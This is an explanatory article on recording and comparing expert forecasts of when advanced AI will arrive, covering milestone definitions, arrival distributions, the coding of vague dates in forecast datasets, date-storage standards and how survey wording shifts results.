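# Recording and comparing expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

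## What does a timeline forecast state, and what does it leave out?

A timeline forecast states when a given milestone in artificial intelligence will arrive, such as a system that can do nearly any office job or one that changes society as much as the steam engine did. Academics, heads of AI companies, professional forecasters and bloggers all make such forecasts, often without giving a probability. Surveys, forecasting websites and databases collect them, and governments and investors consult the results when they plan. The dates vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, attributes much of the apparent disagreement to different definitions of the thing forecast. It adds that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.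 Readers need to know what each forecast states to tell whether two forecasts really disagree or only define the milestone differently.

Anyone who enters the forecast "transformative AI by the 2030s" in a database has to guess at a lot. The forecast leaves out what would have to happen for AI to count as transformative, and whether the speaker thinks this is nearly certain, more likely than not, or only a serious possibility. It also leaves out whether a war or a ban on AI research would void it, when the speaker held the view, and whether the view is the speaker's own or the output of a model the speaker was describing. Even the date is ambiguous, since "by the 2030s" can mean before the decade begins or before it ends.

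Published forecasts have the same gaps. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that trend extrapolation suggests a "digital worker" able to do most virtual jobs will arrive by the early 2030s. The milestone is reasonably clear, but the sentence gives no probability, and readers can't tell whether the writer expects this to happen or is only reporting where the trend line goes.

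### The milestones

Four milestones are common in timeline forecasts. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual or economically valuable work, but it has no agreed definition, so a record of an AGI forecast should include whose definition the forecaster had in mind.

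The first term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky defined it there in 2016 and meant it to be more inclusive than AGI, because a system might transform society while lacking many human abilities. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who met the definition misunderstood it. They thought of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed in business, which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or either world war did. He also noted that the AI might arrive, and more or less lock in its effects, well before most of those effects appeared. Even with the comparison to the industrial revolution spelled out, *The Transformative Potential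 of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found it far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on that scale.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts that covered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The definitions of both terms included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Two later summaries misstate these definitions. A RAND text by Sarma and colleagues, mostly drafted by language models and checked by researchers, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the instruction rules out. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview of expert forecasts from 80,000 Hours, makes a smaller error. It defines HLMI as doing every task better *or* more cheaply than humans, but the questionnaire requires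 both. A database entry copied from either summary would describe an event that respondents were not asked to forecast.

Sarma and colleagues treat AGI as a family of related concepts. For their own purposes, they use the term to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Other writers use the term differently, sometimes without saying so.

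### The arrival distribution

The most complete forecast of when a chosen milestone will arrive gives, for every future date, the probability that it will have arrived by then. This is the arrival distribution, *F(t)* = P(*T* ≤ *t*), where *T* is the arrival date. *F(t)* never falls as *t* moves later, and it never reaches 100% if the forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive. The table gives an invented example for a forecaster writing at the end of 2026.

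| By the end of | Chance that the milestone has arrived | Chance added per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 10% | 7% |
| 2029 | 20% | 10% |
| 2030 | 28% | 8% |
| 2031 | 34% | 6% |
| 2032 | 39% | 5% |
| 2033 | 43% | 4% |
| 2034 | 47% | 4% |
| 2035 | 50% | 3% |
| 2040 | 62% | 2.4% |
| 2050 | 75% | 1.3% |
| 2075 | 90% | 0.6% |
| 2100 | 95% | 0.2% |

The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, here the end of 2035. Dates for other probabilities are defined the same way, and statisticians call them all quantiles. The 10% date is the end of 2028 and the 90% date is the end of 2075, so this forecaster gives an 80% chance of arrival in the 47 years between them. The 5% at the bottom of the table covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all.

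The modal year is the year the forecaster thinks most likely, with the largest *F(y)* − *F(y* − 1*)*. In the table it is 2029, which has a 10% probability and falls six years before the median date. The forecaster still gives an 80% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2029.

There is no contradiction here. An arrival cannot come before the present, so the early probability crowds into a few years, while the late probability thins out over many decades. No single year after 2035 gets more than 2.4%, yet half of the total lies beyond that date. If the forecaster grew more doubtful and moved ten percentage points from the years 2030–2035 to the years after 2050, the median date would slip to 2040 and the modal year would stay at 2029. (An average date would be no help: with any probability at all on "never", it has no finite value.)

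The distinction between mode and median mattered for *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario in this field. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027, but by publication lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that "intelligence explosion" had already moved to 2028. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the 2027 date because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing the story would have been annoying. Alexander's own median was later than Kokotajlo's. Newspapers afterwards confused the mode with the median.

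Real arrival distributions tend to be lopsided like the invented one. *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) is a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. On 3 November 2025, the combined forecast of 156 people had a 25% date in February 2030, a median in February 2039 and a 75% date in May 2058. The first two dates are nine years apart, and the last two are nineteen years apart. The forecast also put a 10.4% chance on arrival after 2100, where the question's scale ends, so the 90% date is beyond the scale and can't be read from the forecast.

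Most forecasters publish only a few points of the distribution. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. These points place his median date at roughly 2060, his 10% date before 2036 and his 75% date, if his probability ever reaches 75%, after 2100. Readers cannot infer his modal year from them, because very differently shaped curves pass through the same points.

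### The date of the forecast and its assumptions

A forecast can be badly misleading without the date on which someone held it. On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened slightly but not changed much. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. By 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it more likely than not that this milestone would arrive in 2027. A journalist who quoted the group's view "in autumn 2026" could have meant either forecast.

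The November forecast is conditional, because it applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post about the same update, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledged that laboratories or governments might act together to limit the pace of AI, which would move the dates later. If they did, and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast would not have been shown wrong, because its condition would not have been met. A database that stores "2027" without the condition would still count the forecast as a miss.

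### Where the forecasts come from

Public statements, such as interviews, essays, talks and social media posts, are the most plentiful source of forecasts but also the least complete. 80,000 Hours, summarizing what the leaders of AI companies were saying in January 2025, reports that they expected AGI in two to five years and labels the definition "unclear". People who collect forecasts can add to the problem by filling in what a speaker left out. Under *2025 in ai predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, one commenter asked how the year 2035 had become attached to a prediction by the research group Forethought. The group had predicted a century's progress within a decade of transformative AI arriving, but that prediction gave no calendar date because it didn't specify when the decade would start.

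Surveys put the same question to many people, so the milestone and the assumptions are at least written down. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Each respondent who got a question about dates gave three pairs of a year and a probability, from which the survey team estimated a full probability distribution over arrival dates. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption". The respondents are AI researchers but, as Grace and colleagues point out, not experts in forecasting.

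On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, anyone who registers can answer a question and change their answer later, and the site combines the current answers into one distribution. Each question has written conditions for deciding when the milestone has arrived. Nearly 2,000 people have answered one Metaculus question on AGI, whose four conditions include robotic skills. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. It also warns that respondents seem to be unusually interested in AI, so they are hardly representative even of forecasters.

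Quantitative models, such as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute a date from measured trends and explicit assumptions. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Predicting when it will arrive requires an estimate of how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) such a system would take. The original version based this estimate on time horizons, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. But it is unclear which time horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an automated coder, and people disagree so much about the shape of the trend that the resulting dates can be far apart. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had come to prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the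 engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extend that trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

A model's output can differ from what its makers believe. The AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates the model's outputs from "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which the forecasters adjust for whatever they think the model gets wrong. Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's date. His median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A model can also produce more than one date, since a single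 run with every parameter set to its median value can give a significantly different answer from the median of many runs with randomly drawn parameters.

### A well-specified personal forecast

Scott Alexander's June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, *My AI Opinions*, includes nearly everything that a record of a forecast needs. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In his "modal scenario", the course of events he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, three years before his median.

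He also distinguishes between AI being able to do the jobs and actually doing them. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work less than three years after AGI arrives, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. His median of 2034 is therefore for the arrival of AGI, not for the automation of office work. Adding ten years to it does not give 2044 as his median for AI doing half of knowledge work, because the median of a sum is not in general the sum of the medians.

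Alexander says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, siding with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones, so a collector who listed all three men would not have three independent opinions. In a footnote, he makes all the numbers conditional on no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. Later in the Astral Codex Ten post, he puts the chance of a well-designed pause between the United States and China at about 40%, at some time before AI reaches the point where humans could no longer stop it. Since that point may come years after AGI, some of the 40% covers pauses that would come too late to delay AGI. He does not say how much, so readers cannot work out his median date for AGI in a world where a pause may happen.

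## How is a loosely worded date turned into data?

Few public forecasts are as complete as Alexander's. Most are a single sentence with one date, and whoever enters them in a database has to decide what to record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect such forecasts. They searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s. Of these, 95 included a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Two groups of researchers then coded the dated predictions by different rules and got different results.

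### One year for each statement

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each prediction to a single year, which they called its "median" estimate for human-level AI. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, Stuart Armstrong, who did the coding, used that year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. For a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's date. He did not adjust dates predicted for partial AI or for AI well beyond human level, because the list held few of either kind and about as many of one as of the other.

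The column labelled "median" also contains the years forecasters thought most likely and the dates by which they were nearly certain advanced AI would arrive. Only dates given with a 50% probability are medians, but the spreadsheet does not distinguish them from the others.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" required judgment, because they can describe either a range that starts now or just an end date. Armstrong read extracts from the sources to decide which was meant. In the post that released the spreadsheet, he invited readers to make their own estimates from a copy without his, and told them to choose their criteria before they began. The list also includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, although he no longer stood by it when he released the data.

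### Two bounds for each statement

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same list, can give a statement two dates. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year in which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year in which it implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. Most forecasters didn't use these terms, so the coders interpreted their statements as closely as they could.

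Confusingly, the "minimum" year is an upper limit on the forecaster's median date, because anyone who thinks AI more likely than not by 2060 has a median date of 2060 or earlier. Similarly, the "maximum" year is a lower limit on the median date. If a statement supplies only one of the two years, the result is a bounded record, an entry that gives only limits for a date. Statisticians call such entries censored.

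The table below applies both rules to four invented statements, as if someone had made each of them in 2012.

| Statement | Armstrong and Sotala's single year | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will come in about 100 years" | 2112 | 2112 | 2112 |
| "AI will come within 100 years" | 2062 if read as a range, 2112 if read as an end date | 2112 | none |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | 2080 | none | 2080 |
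| "AI will exist before 3000" | 2506 if read as a range, 3000 if read as an end date | 3000 | none |

Under the single-year rule, a coder who reads "within 100 years" as a range dates it 50 years earlier than "in about 100 years". AI Impacts notes that people who use these two phrases probably don't mean dates 50 years apart. A single year also doesn't show whether the speaker expected AI before or after it. Armstrong's criteria don't mention denials, but a coder following them could only record "AI will not be here by 2080" as 2080, because the speaker gave no other year and no range. The entry then looks like a forecast that AI will arrive in 2080, although the speaker may expect it in 2081, in 2300 or never.

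The two-bound rule preserves the direction of a prediction but works poorly for "before 3000". The speaker probably chose a remote year to express certainty and may well expect AI this century. 3000 is correct as an upper limit, but anyone who averages the minPY column treats it as a date the speaker had in mind. For "about 2045", AI Impacts enters 2045 as both limits, which omits the speaker's "about".

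A recorded limit can also depend on the question asked. Someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020 will answer yes if asked "Will there be AI in 2060?", and the coder will enter a minPY of 2060. AI Impacts therefore warns that the minPY dates in its graph are later than the dates by which these people would put the chance at 50%. The warning doesn't cover people who said only "not by 2080". They have no minPY and are left out of the graph, so the people who remain may look more optimistic than the whole group.

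### What the cleaning removed

AI Impacts also cut the list from 95 predictions to 65. It removed survey results that the original had counted as single predictions, duplicates from different sources, entries that didn't seem to concern general AI, and some data that appeared to come from a biased search. It added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. The last sheet of the spreadsheet still lists the deleted rows, most with an explanation.

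One cleaning rule deleted predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. This stops a few prolific forecasters from dominating the totals, but it also erases their changes of mind. If Armstrong had published a new date in 2012 to replace his prediction of 2207, the cleaned list would have kept only one of the two, and readers could not have seen that he had revised his view. The rule works for counting opinions, but it makes the list nearly useless for studying revisions unless someone restores the deleted rows.

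### What the two codings found

| | Single year, original list | Single year, cleaned list | minPY, cleaned list | maxIY, cleaned list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

On the cleaned list, the median is 2030 under one rule and 2037 under the other. Both medians come from the same collection of statements, so the gap is due entirely to the rules. A statement with only one bound counts toward only one median, so the two medians summarize overlapping sets of statements and are not a range that a typical forecaster gave.

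AI Impacts calls the means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates determine them. In a list of 65 dates, changing one late entry from 2100 to 3000 raises the mean by almost 14 years but does not change the median.

The coded dates let both groups test some popular beliefs about AI forecasts. According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the number of years from the forecast to the predicted date.

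Another belief is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away. In the original list, 34 of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. Part of that cluster could come from the coding, since a coder who takes the midpoint records "within forty years" as twenty years. AI Impacts found that forecasts from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years ahead, which it considers unsurprising because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The six made before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

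### Who made the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion was that experts and non-experts predicted indistinguishable dates. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (also posted on the AI Impacts blog as *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*), Grace (2016) traced this to a misread spreadsheet column, and both men agreed with her. She explained that the public data never divided people into experts and non-experts. One column recorded how each prediction had been reached, and a possible entry was "expert authority", which apparently meant that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. That entry appeared 62 times, exactly the number of experts in the paper. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

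AI Impacts sorted the forecasters again by their apparent field of work. Among predictions made from 2000 onward, the differences are large.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Researchers who worked on AGI gave a median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. With only 13 people in one group and 16 in the other, changing a few entries could shift that figure considerably, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier. In a breakdown by time remaining that Armstrong contributed to Grace's post, 54% of the AGI researchers' predictions put arrival 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of the other AI researchers'. He noted that these figures also rest on little data, but they point in the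 same direction.

AI Impacts then compared the public statements with surveys of similar people. The descriptions in the next table come from its *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017).

| Survey | Median minPY in comparable statements | Median in the survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel interviews, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel interviews, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
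| AGI-09, attendees of a 2009 AGI conference | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI, attendees of a 2011 conference on the impacts of AGI | 2033–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| Klein, readers of a blog | 2030–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| AI@50, an informal poll of conference-goers | 2051–2062 | 2056 | within range |
| Bainbridge, 26 expert technologists | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than statements by similar people, and the four numerical differences average just under ten years. It had expected a gap, because people volunteer a prediction when they have something exciting to say, while surveys also reach people who don't. The true gap could be larger, since a minPY from a public statement may be later than the speaker's median date.

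The size of the gap is uncertain, though. AI Impacts offers it only as a ballpark estimate, and both datasets include the Kruel interviews. The Bainbridge comparison uses 2062 for people outside AI and futurism, but the median of that group's recent predictions is 2101. AI Impacts doesn't explain the difference. Using 2101 changes the Bainbridge figure from +23 to −16 and lowers the average of the four differences to zero.

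### Three readings of "by the 2030s"

A forecast such as "transformative AI by the 2030s" is harder to code than one that names a single year. Even after the coder has decided that the speaker means a median date, and reads each year as the end of that year, the phrase has three possible meanings.

| Reading | Years in which the median date can fall | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decade begins | 2029 or earlier | 2029 | none |
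| During the decade | 2030 to 2039 | 2039 | 2029 |
| By the end of the decade | 2039 or earlier | 2039 | none |

The surrounding text sometimes shows which reading is meant. A speaker who adds "so we have at least four years" in 2026 rules out the 2020s. If the meaning is still unclear, "2039 or earlier" is the safest entry because it covers every year that the other two readings allow. The date of the forecast is also a lower limit, since nobody who thinks the milestone is still ahead can have a median date in the past.

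Many databases would store 2035 instead. That year is tempting because it is near the middle of the decade (Armstrong's rule would give 2034), but the speaker never named it. The entry now looks the same as one from someone who specifically predicted 2035. The database also puts this forecaster two years ahead of someone who said 2037, although even on the narrowest reading the forecaster's date could be anywhere from seven years earlier to two years later than 2037. If the forecaster later says "2032", the database shows a three-year revision where there may have been none.

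Wikidata, the open database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, contains false precision of this kind. Its *Help:Dates* page reports that in February 2022 the database held 23,879 birth dates on 1 January and 10,999 on 2 January. Some of those people were born on New Year's Day, and officials registered others under that date because nobody knew the right one. But some databases also fill in 1 January when they have only the year, and conversions to Wikidata turned some of these placeholders into birthdays. A chart of AI forecasts could acquire a peak at 2035 in the same way. Analysts can calculate a midpoint from the two limits, but they can't recover the limits from "2035".

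### How to store decades and open ranges

A single column for the predicted year can't record these distinctions. The wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines* has such a column, and its entries include "2000", "<2030", ">2041" and "2036, 2060, 2100". The last of these is Karnofsky's forecast, whose three probabilities appear only in the text beside it. For a survey by Toby Walsh, the column lists both 2026, the year by which non-experts gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 2109, the year by which AI experts gave a 90% chance. Sorting the column therefore mixes dates that mean different things.

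The date "<2030" is misleading. It summarizes a survey at a 2011 conference in which nearly half of the 60 participants expected AGI before 2030. Since that is less than half, the middle respondent did not expect AGI that early.

Editors of historical databases have dealt with vague dates for much longer. In Getty's thesaurus of place names, each date has a free-text field for readers and two fields for the earliest and latest years that the text implies. Editors may estimate the two years, which readers don't see, but they need an authoritative source for any estimate in the text. The same arrangement works for forecasts. One field holds the speaker's own words, and two others hold the earliest and latest years, either of which is left blank if it is missing.

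A database also needs a rule for "about". *Approximate Dates*, from the Syriac history reference work Syriaca.org, adds fifty years on either side when a source gives "circa" and a century, to avoid "a level of precision not supported by the sources". Coders of AI forecasts have no agreed margin for "about 2045", but they could choose one and apply it throughout.

#### The Extended Date/Time Format

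A database can also store both limits in one short string. The Library of Congress' *Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF) Specification* (2019) defines a notation for this, based on the international standard ISO 8601-2. The strings below use this notation.

| What the record has to express | String |
|---|---|
| One year in the 2030s | `203X` or `[2030..2039]` |
| 2039 or an earlier year | `[..2039]` |
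| After 2050 | `[2051..]` |
| About 2045 | `2045~` |
| In the 2030s, and the forecaster's own best estimate is 2035 | `2035S3` |

The `X` marks an unspecified digit. The `S3` means that only the first three digits are significant, so `2035S3` is some year from 2030 to 2039, with an estimate of 2035. This form suits a forecaster who gave both the decade and the estimate. If the forecaster said only "the 2030s", it would again record a year they never gave.

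The arrival of AI is a single event, so its date needs brackets. `[..2039]` describes one event in 2039 or some earlier year, while `../2039` describes a period that ends in 2039, such as a reign. The limits are inclusive, so "after 2050" becomes `[2051..]`. None of these strings allows for "or never", so a database has to record that possibility separately.

Bauman (2026), in *Dates and Times in DH*, a guide for digital humanities projects, explains that in ISO 8601 `196` denotes the whole of the 1960s and `196X` a single unstated year in that decade. A median date that falls in some year of the 2030s is therefore written `203X`, not `203`. A spreadsheet would probably also read `203` as a number. Nor is `203` valid EDTF, since the Library of Congress lists no three-digit form for decades and tells users to suppress basic ISO features that it doesn't list.

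Software differs in how much of the format it supports. `203X` and `2045~` belong to Level 1, but the brackets and the `S` belong to Level 2, and a program can comply with the format without reading them. Files that follow the 2012 draft use a lower-case `u` where the current version uses `X`. The format may change again, because ISO's *Date and time* (2019), the catalogue entry for the standard, lists a 2025 amendment and a forthcoming revision. A database should therefore note which version it uses.

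#### Wikidata's precision codes

Wikidata stores a date as a full timestamp with a separate code for its precision. Code 9 stands for a year, 8 for a decade and 7 for a century. To enter "the 2030s", an editor can type any year from 2030 to 2039 and change the precision to 8, and the site will display the decade. The stored timestamp may still contain a specific year, such as 2035, so a program that copies the timestamp without the code will record a more precise date than the source gave.

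Timestamps can cause another error. Wikidata sets the month and day to zero when they are unknown, and Wikimedia's *JSON*, which documents the data format, warns that some software may turn 1952 with no month or day into something like 31 December 1951. The same fault would move a timestamp for 2030 into 2029, and a forecast for the 2030s would become one for the 2020s.

The boundaries of a century also differ slightly between systems. Wikidata counts the twenty-first century from 2001 to 2100, while Bauman gives 2000 to 2099 for ISO 8601, so the period covered by a forecast of AI "this century" can end in either 2099 or 2100.

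Wikidata has two qualifiers for open ranges, "earliest date" and "latest date". The main date must be imprecise enough to cover the whole range, or else the editor sets it to "unknown value". A median date after 2050 would have an unknown value and an earliest date of 2051. The data format also has "before" and "after" fields that seem suited to this, but Wikidata doesn't use them, and Wikimedia says it may drop them.

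### Counting with bounded records

Bounded records can still answer numerical questions. Suppose a database holds three forecasts of the same milestone:

- Ana's median date is in 2045 or earlier.
- Ben's median date is between 2030 and 2039.
- Carla's median date is after 2050.

At least one third and at most two thirds of the three have a median date by the end of 2039. Ben certainly does, Carla certainly doesn't, and Ana might, because her record is compatible with a median date of either 2032 or 2044.

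The same reasoning works for any number of records. For each record, *a* is the earliest year it allows for the forecaster's median date and *b* is the latest, with *a* = −∞ or *b* = ∞ where the record gives no limit. The share of forecasters whose median date has passed by the end of year *t* is at least the share of records with *b* ≤ *t* and at most the share with *a* ≤ *t*.

| By the end of | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
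|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2035 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2039 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2045 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2060 | 2/3 | 1 |

These limits don't depend on guesses about what the three people think, but a coder's single figure can. A coder who stores Ana's forecast as 2045 gets one third for 2039. A coder who treats it as a range starting in 2026 and stores the midpoint, 2035, gets two thirds. A coder who deletes it as too vague gets one half. All three answers look exact, but the records don't support any one of them over the others.

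With hundreds of records, the limits may be too far apart to be useful. Statisticians then often use Turnbull's estimator (Turnbull 1976, *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*), which finds the distribution of dates that would make the recorded limits most probable. Turnbull proved that such a distribution can rise only in innermost intervals, which run from some record's lower limit to some record's upper limit with no other limit in between. In the example, these are 2030–2039 and the years after 2050.

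To find the shares, the method starts from a guess, such as half in each interval. It divides every record among the innermost intervals that the record covers, in proportion to the current shares, then adds up the results to get new shares. It repeats these steps until the shares settle. Ana's record covers 2030–2039 and excludes the years after 2050, so all of it goes to the earlier interval, as does all of Ben's. Carla's goes to the later one. The estimate for 2039 is therefore two thirds, the top of the possible range.

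Another expert, Dev, says only that his median date is in 2100 or earlier. His record covers both intervals (the later one now ends in 2100), so the method splits it between them in the proportion estimated from the other records, and the estimate remains two thirds. But the limits for 2039 widen to one quarter and three quarters. Software for this calculation is easy to find. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation for survival data* (Belzile, 2026) describes a package for the statistical language R that takes the lower and upper limits of each record, with infinity entered when there is no upper limit.

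The single figure depends on assumptions that aren't required for the limits. Turnbull assumes that the observations are independent and that the limits give no information about the true date except that it lies within them. Public forecasts often violate both assumptions. Forecasters copy one another, and a person who volunteers "by 2045" has usually picked that year because it is close to what they believe.

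Turnbull also distinguishes censored observations, whose values are known only within limits, from truncated ones, which the analyst never learns about. If an AI researcher expects no advanced AI for a century and never says so, that forecast is truncated. Turnbull's method can adjust for such missing forecasts, but only if the analyst knows which predicted dates would have gone unstated, and no collection of public AI forecasts includes that information.

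## How much do the question and the respondents move the date?

Surveys avoid most of the guesswork of coding public statements, but their dates still depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. The best evidence about wording comes from the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016, in which randomly chosen groups answer different versions of a question. If two large random groups give very different dates, the cause is almost certainly the question, since both groups should contain much the same range of opinion.

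### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal). They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded (15% of the working addresses). The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would be no more likely than others to respond. Offering $50 substantially raised the response rate in a small trial, and the team then offered everyone the same amount.

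The team randomly assigned each respondent a question and a wording, and both assignments affect the dates. Some respondents were asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and others when full automation of labor (FAOL) would. The groups were unequal by design, and the published forecasts use 1,714 answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Half of all respondents got a "fixed-probabilities" wording and half a "fixed-years" wording, and each person kept the same wording throughout the survey.

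Respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Those given the fixed-years wording estimate how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the longest period is 40 years instead of 50, because an earlier survey used 40 by mistake and the team kept it so that the answers would be comparable.

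Some respondents misunderstood the questions. The team found 196 who gave lower probabilities for later dates, although the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later, and removed those answers. Some people entered a calendar year, such as 2033, where the form required a number of years, and the team converted these.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

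Forecasts from respondents who got the fixed-probabilities wording reached a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years after 2023, in 2040, while forecasts from those who got the fixed-years wording reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two halves of the respondents with equal weight.

Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers whether the question asks for a date or a probability. If they believe that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, they should answer "20 years" when asked about 50%, and "50%" when asked about 20 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers before any curve-fitting, and they show that respondents as a group were not consistent.

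| Milestone | Median answers, fixed probabilities | Median answers, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

The median respondent answered 20 years when asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%. When the question instead specified the number of years and asked for the chance, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years. The twofold difference is therefore in the raw answers and doesn't come from the later statistical analysis.

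The same thing happens with narrower milestones. When respondents estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked instead to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Grace and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of their paper that the fixed-years wording also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

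Random assignment gave the two groups the same knowledge of AI on average, so better information on one side can't explain the 17 years between their answers. Either at least one wording draws out dates that differ from what people would say after more thought, or many respondents have no settled view. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate. Weighting the two wordings equally is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't make 2047 more trustworthy than 2040 or 2057.

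They also treat such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts in general, and cite a more extreme case from a related study by Karger and colleagues. College graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI in that study differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they work with numbers, but the HLMI answers show that the way a question is asked affects them too.

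The result gives a rough minimum for a meaningful difference between surveys. If a different team had asked the same researchers only the fixed-probabilities question in the same month, it would have reported about 2040. That would have appeared to disagree with the published 2047 by seven years, even though the researchers' opinions were the same.

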